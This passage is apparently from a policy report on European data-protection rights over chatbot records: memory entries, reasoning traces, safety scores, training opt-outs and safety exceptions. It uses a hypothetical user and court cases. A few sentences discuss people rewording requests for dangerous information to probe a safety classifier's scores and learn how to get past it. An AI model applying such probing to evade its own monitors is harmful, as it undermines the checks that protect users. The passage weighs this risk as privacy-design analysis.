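Ola gave each driver a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that a lower court treated the fraud score as profiling in 2021 and ordered Ola to disclose the personal data behind it. On appeal, Ola also had to explain how it used the score and the profile in automated decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* says the explanation had to be complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision. The trade news site TaxiPoint reported that the companies also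 had to disclose drivers' internal profiles and performance tags.

Uber had shut some drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. It said staff had reviewed those decisions, which mattered because the GDPR's strongest protections apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. The judges found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". They also rejected both companies' argument that explaining their fraud detection would expose trade secrets and help people evade it. They held that withholding the information was out of proportion to the harm of an unexplained dismissal. This account comes from Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer.

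Uber did not fully comply. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October the company was ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

Like a chatbot's safety score, a fraud probability score estimates whether someone is breaking the rules. But the drivers had lost their income, and the judges weighed the companies' secrecy against that loss. Mara has lost nothing because of her low distress score. Someone whose provider had closed their account would have a much stronger case.

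### A refused phone contract

In the leading case on explanations, an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was good.

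The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that people have a right to an explanation of such decisions. However complex the system is, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

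By this standard, a raw reasoning trace would be a poor explanation, because it is often long and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Mara would benefit more from learning that the model would not have guessed that she was pregnant if she had been sick in the evenings. She could still ask for the sentences about her in the trace, because the right to a copy of one's data is separate from the right to an explanation.

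The right to an explanation applies only when an automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An ordinary reply about nausea would not qualify, but closing a user's account might, especially if the user depended on it for work.

Under the same judgment, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that a blanket rule of this kind is incompatible with the GDPR.

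The GDPR requires a company to tell people about data it collects from them, and about data it obtains elsewhere. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that neither duty covers data a company creates itself, so a company could avoid giving notice by drawing its own inferences. The Court of Justice later confirmed that the second duty does cover data the company generates. But that duty concerns categories of data, so a provider might have to tell Mara that its system infers facts about users' health without telling her what it has inferred about hers.

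### Moderation labels at X

A more recent Dutch case involved records closer to a chatbot's safety records. In October 2023 the social network X restricted a user's account after he posted a message. He learned of the restriction from other people and asked X for his data. A court ordered X to provide more, including notes from Guano, its internal moderation system. X released the notes with large parts blacked out and appealed.

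The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and checked the blacked-out parts one by one, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X argued that showing the user its labels for unsuitable content would help people get around its systems. The judges wanted concrete signs that showing them to this particular user would do so, and X offered none. They took a similar view of the spam labels, some of which were out of date. The advertising labels showed only a level of reliability and revealed nothing about how the system worked.

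X won on two points. It could leave out employees' names, and it could give the day of an automated action without the exact time, because exact times would show people who run bots how fast the system reacts.

A chatbot provider could take the same approach to safety scores. It could tell Mara that a classifier rated her chat "low" for distress on a certain day, without giving the exact score or the threshold for action. It would have a stronger reason to withhold scores from someone who was rewording requests for dangerous information and wanted a score after each attempt. ICTRecht's account suggests that the provider would need to document the risk of disclosing each item it withheld.

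### Correcting a guess

Nowak had a right to see his exam answers, but he couldn't use data protection law to correct the wrong ones. The CJEU explained that whether data are accurate depends on why they were collected. Exam answers are collected to show what a candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is still accurate data. An examiner's comment would be inaccurate if it failed to record what the examiner thought. A candidate who thinks the examiner was wrong has to challenge the mark through any appeal the institute offers.

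Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude from this case law that people cannot use data protection law to correct an assessment even when it is objectively wrong, although they accept that future judgments could change this. The EU's data protection authorities take a more generous view, stating in their guidelines that the right to correction covers opinions and assessments. They give the example of a patient who adds information to a profile that predicts heart disease.

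The view that the right to correction covers inferred data seems right when somebody can check the inference. Custers and Vrabec conclude that the right does not cover inferred data, but they also say that a man listed as female in a database could have the entry corrected. He should be able to do so even if software guessed his sex from his musical tastes.

A probability is harder to correct. Suppose a test shows that Mara isn't pregnant. "She is probably pregnant" was an estimate from a single message, and a negative test doesn't prove the estimate was bad, just as a dry day doesn't disprove a 70% chance of rain. Custers and Vrabec describe a dispute in which the user can argue that the inference is factually wrong, the company can answer that it is statistically sound, and the law doesn't specify who prevails.

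The CJEU's attention to purpose helps here, because the same guess serves different purposes in different records. A reasoning trace records what the model inferred at the time. Changing "probably pregnant" to "probably has a stomach infection" would falsify that record, much like rewriting an exam answer. It would also hide a mistake that Mara might later want to prove. The provider should either keep the original wording and add a note, or delete the passage.

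The memory entry has a different purpose, which is to provide current facts about Mara for use in later conversations. If she isn't pregnant, the entry doesn't serve that purpose, and the provider should change or delete it, even though the original guess was reasonable.

Mara may also want a correction before she knows whether she is pregnant. The entry reads "Mara is pregnant", although the trace included the word "probably". The GDPR lets people complete incomplete data, so she could ask for the entry to read "The system guessed from a message about nausea that Mara may be pregnant", which would be true whatever the test showed.

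Custers and Vrabec doubt that adding a person's statement to their data achieves much, because companies usually store it in a different part of their systems, where the software that analyzes the data never reads it. This is a good objection for a credit database but a weaker one for a chatbot's memory, which is ordinary text that the model reads before it replies. If the provider stored a note such as "Mara says this is wrong" with the entry, it could change the next answer.

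Some predictions can never be checked. Custers and Vrabec note that if a company gives someone a 75% chance of developing cancer within five years, that person cannot tell whether the figure was right, even after five years. Many safety scores have the same problem. Mara could show that a score belonged to another account, or that the classifier had scored a friend's message she had pasted in. But if she only thinks she was less distressed than the classifier estimated, she is disputing an evaluation, as Nowak would have been if he had disputed his mark.

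For such records, deletion may help users more than correction, and it requires them to disclose less. Mara might have to tell the provider about a test result, a miscarriage or an illness to correct the entry about her pregnancy, and the provider would then hold more of her health data than before. If she wants the entry deleted instead, she only has to say that she doesn't want it kept.

### Deletion and what survives it

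The right to erasure applies when a company no longer needs the data, when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground, or when the person successfully objects. Mara's memory entry is an easy case because a provider will usually need explicit consent to store health data, and she can withdraw that consent at any time.

The safety score is harder to remove. Wachter and Mittelstadt note that the EU's data protection authorities have listed preventing fraud, preventing misuse of services and protecting network security among the interests that may outweigh a person's own. A provider could argue that letting users erase records of misuse would free them to misuse the service again. That argument is good for a flag that a human reviewer has confirmed, but weak for a low score on a harmless chat, because keeping that score protects nobody.

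Even a successful request can leave copies behind. If the provider has passed the entry to another company, it normally has to tell that company about the request, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The provider may also have kept a copy for research with the account details removed. If it can no longer tell which records are Mara's, it does not have to re-identify them to delete them.

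The system may also produce the same claim again. Custers and Vrabec compare this to a town that deletes a record by hand and gets it back overnight in an automatic update from the national database. To stop her chatbot from recreating the entry, Mara could delete both the entry and her old message about nausea. Otherwise the provider would need to store an instruction not to record a pregnancy, and that instruction would hint at what she had deleted. A general rule against saving health data, like the one Anthropic applies by default, avoids this problem because it reveals nothing about any one user.

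Deletion also does not undo training that has already happened. During training, a program measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, then slightly adjusts a very large number of numerical weights to reduce the error. If Mara's chat was used in training, its influence is spread across these weights and mixed with the influence of millions of other texts. The provider can't look up her contribution and remove it, as it could with a row in a database.

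Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training runs but doesn't change a model already trained on it. The surest way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which would be extremely expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as *machine unlearning*, that adjust the weights to approximate the result of retraining, but it is difficult to prove that none of the chat's influence remains.

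Custers and Vrabec observe that removing one person's data is unlikely to change how a trained model behaves, so people would have to act in large groups to alter it. One chat among millions is unlikely to resurface in somebody else's conversation, though models sometimes memorize distinctive passages. Mara has more to gain from deleting a memory entry, which the system may consult every time she uses it.

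### Taking records elsewhere and objecting to their use

The right to portability lets people move their data from one service to another in a format that software can read. It covers only data they "provided". Regulators take this to include observed data, such as location records, but not the results of a company's analysis. Mara can take her messages to a competitor, but she has no right to take her safety score or the reasoning trace.

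Memory entries fall in between. Most of the ChatGPT memories in Dash and colleagues' audit restated what the user had said. If Mara types that she is allergic to penicillin and the system saves "Mara is allergic to penicillin", it seems reasonable to say that she provided that fact. The entry about her pregnancy goes beyond what she said, so the right probably doesn't cover it.

According to WageIndicator, the judges in the Ola case held that PDF files did not meet the requirement for a machine-readable format. A provider that sent Mara screenshots of her chats would probably not meet it either.

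The right to object is absolute for direct marketing. If a provider used the entry about her pregnancy to choose advertisements for baby clothes, Mara could make it stop without giving a reason. For other uses, the right applies only if the provider relies on a public task or its own legitimate interests, and the provider can continue if it has compelling grounds, as it often would for safety scoring. Custers and Vrabec suggest that lawmakers consider extending the absolute right to more kinds of processing, particularly processing of inferred data. Extending it to safety scores would go too far, because the people with most reason to object would include those the scores are meant to identify.

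### A right to reasonable inferences

None of these rights lets Mara ask whether the provider should have drawn the inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt's "right to reasonable inferences" is meant to fill that gap, but it is still only a proposal.

The right would cover two kinds of "high-risk" inference. One kind invades people's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to. The other is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, but is used to make an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan. An inference would need to fit only one description, because Wachter and Mittelstadt thought requiring both would exclude too much. Unlike the right to an explanation, their proposed right would also apply when a human made the final decision.

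Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to justify its choice of data, the relevance of the inferences and the reliability of its methods. It would also have to disclose any use of data that stand in for sensitive characteristics, and any surprising links, such as judging people's creditworthiness from how they click. The company should not be the only judge of whether the benefits justify the intrusion. It could still experiment first without meeting these requirements.

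A German law passed in 2009, since replaced, set a similar rule for credit scores. Companies had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data. They could not base a score on someone's address alone, and they had to tell people if they used the address at all.

Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, a person could contest an inference by showing that it was wrong, or by arguing that the source data were irrelevant or the method unreliable. If the inference could be checked, such as whether someone owns a home, they expect the company to correct it, since both sides want accurate data. If it was a prediction, the company would have to consider the objection but could keep the prediction.

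"Mara is pregnant" would count as high-risk because it invades her privacy. The provider could easily justify considering pregnancy while answering her question, since a reply about nausea that ignored the possibility might be unsafe. Saving the guess as a fact would be much harder to justify, because one message about feeling sick is weak evidence and few later conversations would need the information.

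The proposal fits a bank better than a chatbot. A bank knows in advance that it will predict whether customers repay their loans, and it can test those predictions against what happens. A chatbot may draw inferences from almost anything a user mentions, so its provider could not list them all beforehand. The provider would have to justify categories of inference instead, such as health conditions inferred from symptoms, and perhaps only those it intended to store. Passing guesses in a reasoning trace would then be largely unregulated, which seems acceptable if the provider soon deletes the trace and doesn't reuse it.

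### Trade secrets, cost and free expression

Companies object that inferences and the methods behind them are valuable secrets. EU law defines a trade secret so broadly that Wachter and Mittelstadt expected it to cover inferred data, and in 2019 they saw this as a major barrier to their proposal. The barrier is lower now that companies have to show the information to a court or an authority. Custers and Vrabec add that a company can describe its processing in general terms. They say this would tell most people more than technical details would, and make the system harder to copy. The objection still has some merit for complete reasoning traces, but much less for the sentences about one user.

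Custers and Vrabec answer the objection about cost by arguing that a company able to retrieve an inference for its own decisions can also retrieve it for the person concerned. This is convincing for memory entries, which the system looks up whenever it needs them. It is less convincing for old reasoning traces, because a provider may never search them by subject. Finding every sentence about Mara would require another model to read them all. That model would make mistakes, and it would process her health data again. A provider could avoid much of this work by deleting traces sooner.

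The free expression objection is that people and companies are entitled to form opinions about others without justifying them first. A landlord may privately think a tenant is unreliable, and a law that made him prove it would be oppressive. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right they propose has to be balanced against free expression and the freedom to run a business, and they would let a company keep its opinion after hearing a person's challenge. This answers much of the objection but also weakens the right, because the company could refuse to change a prediction that someone contests.

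Free expression includes the freedom to receive information, so users have an interest in it too. If a provider had to justify every sensitive guess in advance, it might train its model to avoid them altogether, and Mara could get an answer about nausea that never mentioned pregnancy. If the duty to justify covered only inferences that a provider stores or uses for another purpose, the model could raise the possibility with her without recording it.

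## What does a training opt-out cover?

Mara can keep her conversations out of training without making a legal request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have a *training opt-out*, a setting that lets users tell the provider not to train models on their chats. It clearly covers the messages she types and the answers she reads. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides to the setting do not mention most of the other records. There are exceptions even for her messages, and she can trigger one by clicking a thumbs-down button.

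A user has to find the opt-out setting herself. All five services that Christakis compared in February 2026 trained on consumer chats by default. Christakis also cites a 2025 study of six American developers, in which Jennifer King and colleagues found the same default at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

### Which records the setting names

OpenAI calls its switch for model training "Improve the model for everyone". The company's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says the switch is on by default for personal accounts, and that OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts by default. When the switch is on, OpenAI may train on the person's prompts, the model's responses, and files and images.

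OpenAI also named memory entries as possible training material in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the post that introduced memory, and its *Your Year with ChatGPT* refers to "chats and saved memories". The current memory guide uses the broader phrase "remembered information", which should include the profile that ChatGPT now compiles from past chats. If Mara turns the switch off, OpenAI should therefore stop training on the note "Mara is pregnant" as well as on the chat it came from.

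Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives a different list of data the company may use: the entire conversation, the user's custom styles and preferences, and data from Claude's browser extension. Memory entries are not on the list. Anthropic might count an entry as part of any conversation that Claude uses it in, but the guide does not specify this.

| Record | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
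| Visible answer | Named | Named, as part of the conversation |
| Memory entry | Named | Not mentioned |
| Profile summary | Probably included in "remembered information" | Not mentioned |
| Reasoning trace | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Chat title | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Safety score | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Age estimate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Neither company expressly excludes any of these records from training. Anthropic does exclude raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the chat. If Claude opened a letter from Mara's doctor in her Drive, Anthropic would not train on the letter itself. But if Claude then wrote "Your doctor confirms that you are ten weeks pregnant", that sentence would be part of the conversation, and Anthropic could train on it if Mara had left the setting on.

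It is unclear whether a training opt-out covers records that the guides leave out. Mara could argue that a company may use her data only for purposes it has told her about, so it may not train on an unlisted record. The GDPR supports her, because it requires companies to explain their purposes. A provider could reply that the opt-out applies only to conversations, which would exclude a safety score. OpenAI's South Korean privacy policy (2026) offers an opt-out from training on "your Content" and refers to content "you provide us". Mara did not provide her safety score, so on the wording alone the provider has the better argument about scores and age estimates. Chat titles, which the guides also leave out, matter less because they only summarize conversations that the opt-out already covers.

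The same policy allows OpenAI to remove identifying details from personal data and use the result to improve its services and conduct research. It lists training as an example of improving services, so a broad reading would let OpenAI train on de-identified chats from people who had opted out. The more natural reading is that a de-identified chat is still the user's content and the opt-out still applies to it. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the policy.

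The companies also differ on old chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that "new conversations" will not be used for training once a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about earlier ones. Anthropic promises to leave both old and new chats out of future training, although it won't remove them from training runs that have already started. If Mara opted out the day after asking about her nausea, Anthropic's policy would keep that chat out of future training, but OpenAI's might not. She could delete the chat, but she would lose the advice she wanted to keep.

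Google's training setting for Gemini is called Keep Activity, and Solanasis' *AI Training Opt-Out Guide* describes it as generally on by default for adults. The same setting controls whether Gemini keeps a chat history, so opting out of training means giving up that history. Christakis criticizes one of the five services for this kind of trade-off and recommends that every provider let people keep their full history with training turned off, as ChatGPT and Claude already do.

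### The thumbs-down button

On ChatGPT, clicking thumbs-down on a response allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Suppose Mara has opted out, and she clicks thumbs-down on the chatbot's remark about waiting until twelve weeks because she never said she was pregnant. OpenAI could then train on the chatbot's wrong guess, her symptoms, and anything else she had typed in that chat.

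When someone rates an answer, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's email address or other ID before using the conversation, and does not combine the conversation with the user's other chats. It may then use the conversation for research, to study how people behave, or to train models.

Christakis found that on at least two of the five services, rating an answer silently overrides the opt-out. The companies' approach has some merit, because an engineer can learn little from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer, and the answer may make sense only in context. Someone who rates an answer also probably wants the company to do something about it. But Mara wanted the company to fix one sentence, and she had already told it not to train on her chats. When she rates the answer, the company could ask whether to send the whole conversation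 or only that answer. Anthropic could ask this in the feedback form that Claude already shows users when they click.

OpenAI has another exception for its Trusted Access programs, which support more sensitive work. During sessions in one of them, Daybreak, OpenAI may use what people type to improve its models even if they have opted out. It says this helps strengthen safeguards against the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The exception does not affect the person's other chats.

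A user can also miss a setting. ChatGPT's voice mode has its own control for sharing data, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has one for sharing the wider contents of a programmer's working environment. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" does not change the Codex control.

### What Anthropic may do with a flagged chat

A *safety exception* lets a provider use conversations its safety systems have flagged, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI's guides to its opt-out do not describe any such general exception, though they allow staff to read chats when investigating abuse. Anthropic has had a safety exception since at least 2024, and the wording has varied.

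| Anthropic text | What the company may do with flagged chats |
|---|---|
| June 2024 policy, main rule on training | Improve how it detects and enforces breaches of its rules, including by training models for its Trust and Safety team |
| June 2024 policy, passage on de-identified data | Train safety classifiers and "internal generative models" |
| Policy since autumn 2025 | Improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies, or "advance AI safety research" |
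| Current help pages | Improve detection and enforcement, including by training models for its Safeguards team |

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) dates from when the company trained on ordinary chats only if the user had agreed, but it could use flagged chats without asking. The main rule suggests that this use was limited to building tools for the staff who enforce the rules. The later passage goes further because it covers internal generative models, which could, for example, write thousands of imitation attacks for testing Claude. In that passage, Anthropic also promised to separate flagged material from the user's ID, but it could reconnect the two if it needed to act against the user.

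In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would begin training on consumer chats more widely. The new policy took effect on 8 October, postponed from 28 September (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out that kept the exceptions for flagged chats and feedback. Anthropic, however, describes the setting as a choice to "allow" the use of chats. The company's summaries of its 2026 revisions mention no change to the safety exception.

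The newer policy's reference to AI safety research could cover almost any work on how a model ought to behave. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags Mara's chat because she asks what dose of a painkiller would be dangerous during pregnancy. The help page's wording would let Anthropic use the chat to teach that classifier to recognize medical questions. The policy's wording could also let researchers use it to study how people describe distress, or to train Claude to answer such questions more carefully.

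The help page doesn't set a firm limit either, because it introduces the Safeguards team's models with the word "including", which makes them only one example of how Anthropic may improve detection and enforcement. Still, training the public version of Claude to give better medical answers would be hard to describe as detection or enforcement. If Anthropic relied on the policy to do that, people who had read only the help page could fairly feel misled. The simplest remedy would be to use the same wording in the policy and on the help page. Whether European law permits this reuse at all is a separate question.

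All of these texts cover conversations, or "inputs and outputs", and leave out the records that the safety system itself generates. A classifier usually learns from examples labeled, for instance, "dangerous" or "harmless", and the score that caused the flag, or a reviewer's verdict on it, would be an obvious label. A safety score could therefore become training material along with the chat, although Anthropic's guides never describe it that way.

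It is also unclear whether Anthropic can train on incognito chats that its safety systems flag. The company promises not to use incognito chats "to improve Claude", even if the user has left training on. But a Safeguards team classifier is arguably not Claude, so the promise may not prevent Anthropic from using a flagged chat to train one. OpenAI's promise about temporary chats is broader because it covers all "OpenAI models", although the company may keep those chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

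### Who falls under a safety exception

In practice, a safety exception applies to everyone whose chats a classifier flags, and most of these people may have done nothing wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a provider scans 1,000,000 chats, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 90% of the dangerous chats (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its *false-positive rate*).

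| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged chats, about 8%, are dangerous. The classifier misjudges only a small share of the chats it reads, but harmless chats are so common that even 1% of them far outnumber the dangerous ones.

The exception matters only for people who have opted out, because the provider could already train on everyone else's chats. If 40% of the chats came from these people, and the classifier worked equally well on their chats, it would flag 4,356 of them, of which 3,996 would be harmless.

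A better classifier, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would flag only 999 harmless chats, and nearly half of all flagged chats would be dangerous. But the share of innocent people under the exception grows as dangerous chats become rarer. If only 100 of the million chats were dangerous, the original classifier would flag 90 of them and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of flagged chats would be dangerous.

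Those people would not be a random selection of users either. A self-harm classifier is more likely to flag someone grieving than someone asking for a recipe, and a violence classifier may flag crime novelists and people describing abuse they have suffered. The exception may therefore fall most heavily on conversations that people particularly want to keep private.

A human reviewer could clear many of these chats, but on its help page Anthropic applies the exception to conversations "flagged for safety review", which suggests that it begins before anyone has reviewed them. The page also includes no promise to restore the opt-out if a reviewer finds nothing wrong. A provider has a reason to keep some of the false alarms, because a classifier needs examples of harmless chats that look dangerous to learn not to flag them. The users whose chats are kept for this purpose still lose the benefit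 of opting out.

### How long the records last

A user's choice about training can affect how long the provider keeps a chat, and so can a flag or a click on a feedback button. Anthropic's periods for consumer accounts are as follows:

| What Anthropic keeps | For how long |
|---|---|
| A chat the user has deleted | Up to 30 days |
| Chats in its training systems, in de-identified form | Up to 5 years |
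| Chats sent as feedback | 5 years |
| The text of chats flagged as breaking its rules | Up to 2 years |
| The safety scores of those chats | Up to 7 years |
| De-identified data for research or statistics | Longer, with no stated limit |

The five-year storage period applies only to chats that the user starts or resumes after turning training on. Christakis objects to tying storage to training because a person who agrees to help improve Claude may not realize they have also agreed to much longer storage. Users can still delete a chat, which keeps it out of future training.

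Anthropic unlinks the training copies from the user's ID, but if it can keep a deleted chat out of the next training run, it presumably can still tell which copy came from which chat. In that case the copies are pseudonymized, like the comments in the Banco Popular case, and are still personal data in Anthropic's hands.

OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days of a user's request, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. At least one of the services Christakis compared can keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them.

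Keeping safety scores for so long creates a problem for anyone the classifier flagged by mistake. Once Anthropic has deleted the text, nobody can reread Mara's question about painkillers and see that it was innocent. Anthropic may need old scores to spot people who repeat the same misuse year after year, but it could do that just as well if it deleted the scores of chats that a reviewer had cleared.

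### Memory, advertising and training

ChatGPT has separate settings for memory, personalized advertising and training, and changing one doesn't change the others. If Mara turned off training, ChatGPT could still use her memory entries to answer her, though she might assume that OpenAI had stopped using her old conversations. If she lived in the United States and had a plan with advertisements, ChatGPT could also use those entries to choose which advertisements she saw.

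A note that a user was planning to move might lead to an advertisement for a removal company. OpenAI states that it does not share people's conversations with advertisers. Both can be true, because OpenAI can choose the advertisement itself without showing the note to the removal company.

If she turned memory off and left training on, OpenAI could still train on her chats. To keep ChatGPT's memories of her out of replies, advertisements and training, she would have to change several settings on different pages. Even then, OpenAI could use her earlier chats for safety in rare cases.

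Separate settings are still better than a single one, because someone may want a chatbot to remember their allergies but not want to help train the next model. However, the names don't make clear what each setting covers, and a person who has found one has little reason to look for another. In Christakis's comparison, the providers other than OpenAI presented their consumer chatbots as free of advertising. Anthropic repeated that commitment in July 2026.

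### Project Lily

In September 2026 it emerged that memory summaries had also reached human readers. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts, which could include sensitive personal information. The contractors' work was partly meant to make ChatGPT less likely to flatter people or present itself as human.

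The contractors did not see usernames, but they could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live.

A reviewer may need that summary to judge an answer. If ChatGPT recommends a vegetarian restaurant in Lyon, the reviewer can't judge the recommendation without knowing whether the user is a vegetarian who lives there. But the summary also reveals things from conversations the reviewer wasn't asked to rate. If Mara asked for help with a cover letter, a contractor checking the letter might learn from the summary that she was pregnant. She might have thought the letter was harmless to share without considering what ChatGPT would attach to it.

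OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before the reviewers see a prompt, and acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. It uses a model called Privacy Filter for this. Constantin notes that OpenAI warns in its description of the model that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Memory summaries could be hard to filter, because a job, a town and a hobby may each look harmless but together identify someone.

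OpenAI allows staff and outside service providers to read conversations to improve its models "unless you have opted out". Under that rule, Project Lily's contractors should have seen chats from people with personal accounts who had left the training switch on, probably without ever having looked at it. They should not have seen chats from business customers who had not chosen to share their data, or from people who had turned the switch off, except perhaps for conversations those people had rated. The opt-out therefore covers more than training, because it also keeps contractors who work on model improvement from reading a person's chats. It does not stop people from reading them to investigate abuse, deal with legal matters or provide support.

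When Cox asked where OpenAI told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer. After the report came out, OpenAI pointed to a help page. The December version of that page lists the reasons for human access and asks people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". Months before the report, Christakis had found that only one of the five services, Gemini, warned people about human review in the chat interface.

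Constantin argues that the Banco Popular judgment settles OpenAI's duty to inform people in Europe. The judgment answers one possible defense, that the contractors saw no usernames, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. A court would still have to decide whether a general statement about service providers on a help page is clear enough. The statement would also have to prepare people for the memory summary, which few would expect from a warning that someone may read their chats.

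Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action in the United States that accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how private their conversations are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it, like OpenAI, uses human reviewers. It said it reviews the chats of users who have the training setting on, after removing account identifiers.

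### Separating the controls

Christakis describes the main problem as "structural opacity", meaning that ordinary users cannot work out what happens to their chats. Christakis did not find widespread abuse, but could compare only the companies' public promises and could not check whether they keep them.

The study's main recommendations include separating safety, analytics (studying how people use a product) and training, both in the settings and in how companies explain them. A feedback click would no longer override a person's choice about training. Christakis also proposes that, where feasible, providers notify people when someone escalates their conversation for review, or let them see a log of the kinds of access that have taken place.

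Safety and training are hard to separate because a safety exception combines them. Scanning a chat for signs of danger is a safety measure, and few people would want a dangerous user to be able to switch it off. Training a model on that chat afterward is a different act, even if the model is a safety classifier. A provider could require the scan and let people refuse the training, but those who refused would include some whose chats would improve the classifier most, such as attackers with new methods. A narrower rule could address this by letting the provider train on confirmed breaches regardless of the setting, while honoring the opt-out for chats that a reviewer had cleared. In the invented example, this would keep the 3,996 harmless chats of people who had opted out from being used for training, provided that someone reviewed them all.

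Notifying people would also carry a risk. If Mara learned that a classifier had misread her question about painkillers, she could ask the provider to delete the score. But someone testing how to get past the classifier would learn just as much from the same message. A notice sent only after a reviewer had cleared the chat would be of little use to an attacker.

Christakis's most ambitious proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. It would bar training and advertising, strictly limit storage and human review, and keep information from these chats separate from the chatbot's other personalization. It would also use encryption, so that people would not have to rely on the company's promises alone. The mode is meant for conversations like Mara's about nausea. But she opened the chat to ask about her employer, and might not have thought of it as a health question until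 she read the answer.

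## May the records be used for safety training, evaluations and monitors?

A chatbot provider in Europe can usually check Mara's conversation for danger as it happens. It has a weaker case for keeping the conversation to train a misuse classifier or test a new model, and the weakest case for using it to train the chatbot itself. All these uses are harder to justify because the conversation concerns her health.

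### What each use needs

Suppose Mara asks what dose of a painkiller would be dangerous during pregnancy. In a *live check*, a classifier scores her message, and sometimes the model's reasoning and draft reply, before she sees an answer. The provider can then block the answer or send the question to a more careful model. It could delete the score when the chat ends, unless a reviewer confirms a breach of the rules.

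To train a *misuse classifier*, a provider needs labeled conversations, including harmless ones that look dangerous, like Mara's. A human reviewer should supply the labels, because a classifier trained on an older one's scores will copy its mistakes.

To build an *evaluation*, a provider can give real conversations to an unreleased model and study its replies. This requires Mara's messages and the earlier answers in the chat, but not the old reasoning trace, because the new model writes its own. In that trace, the new model might also guess that she is pregnant, so the test can create new inferred data about her.

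The provider could also train the *main model* on the chat to teach it a more careful answer about painkillers. To do that, the provider needs her question and a judgment about which reply was better.

| Use | Generated records that help | How long the provider needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Live check | Safety score, sometimes the reasoning trace | Until the chat ends, or longer after a confirmed breach |
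| Training a misuse classifier | Visible answer, safety score or reviewer's label | Until the new classifier has passed its tests |
| Building an evaluation | Earlier visible answers | Until the provider has compared the test with the released model's behavior |
| Training the main model | Visible answer and a rating of it | Until training ends, though the influence on the model remains |

Memory entries are a harder case because a test that leaves out an entry the chatbot used in its reply no longer reproduces the conversation. But most chats about painkillers or cover letters make sense without the user's memory entries, so a provider should have to explain why it needs them.

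### The legitimate-interests test

A company that wants to use personal data without consent often relies on its *legitimate interests*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) how this legal ground applies to AI models. A company has to show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

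The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot, detecting fraud and improving threat detection, so all four safety uses can probably qualify. "Making AI safer" might be too vague, but "reducing false alarms on medical questions" is specific enough for a regulator to test.

Using the data is necessary only if no less intrusive method would work just as well. Live monitoring easily meets this test, because a classifier can't classify a message without processing it. For training and evaluations, the provider has to explain why invented conversations would not work as well, and why it needs as many real ones as it plans to use.

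The balance between the two sides depends heavily on what people expect. According to the EDPB, a line in a privacy policy does not prove that users expect what it describes. Regulators may also ask whether the processing affects only the service the person receives or changes the product for everyone. This distinction favors the live check. Mara would probably expect a chatbot to check her question for danger, but she might be surprised to learn that the question was used in a test for next year's model.

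In the 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU doubted that "product improvement" could justify extensive processing that users did not expect. A provider could reply that safety matters more than ordinary improvement. That argument is convincing for a classifier that detects requests for weapons, but less so for training a chatbot to give better medical advice, which is both a safety measure and a product improvement.

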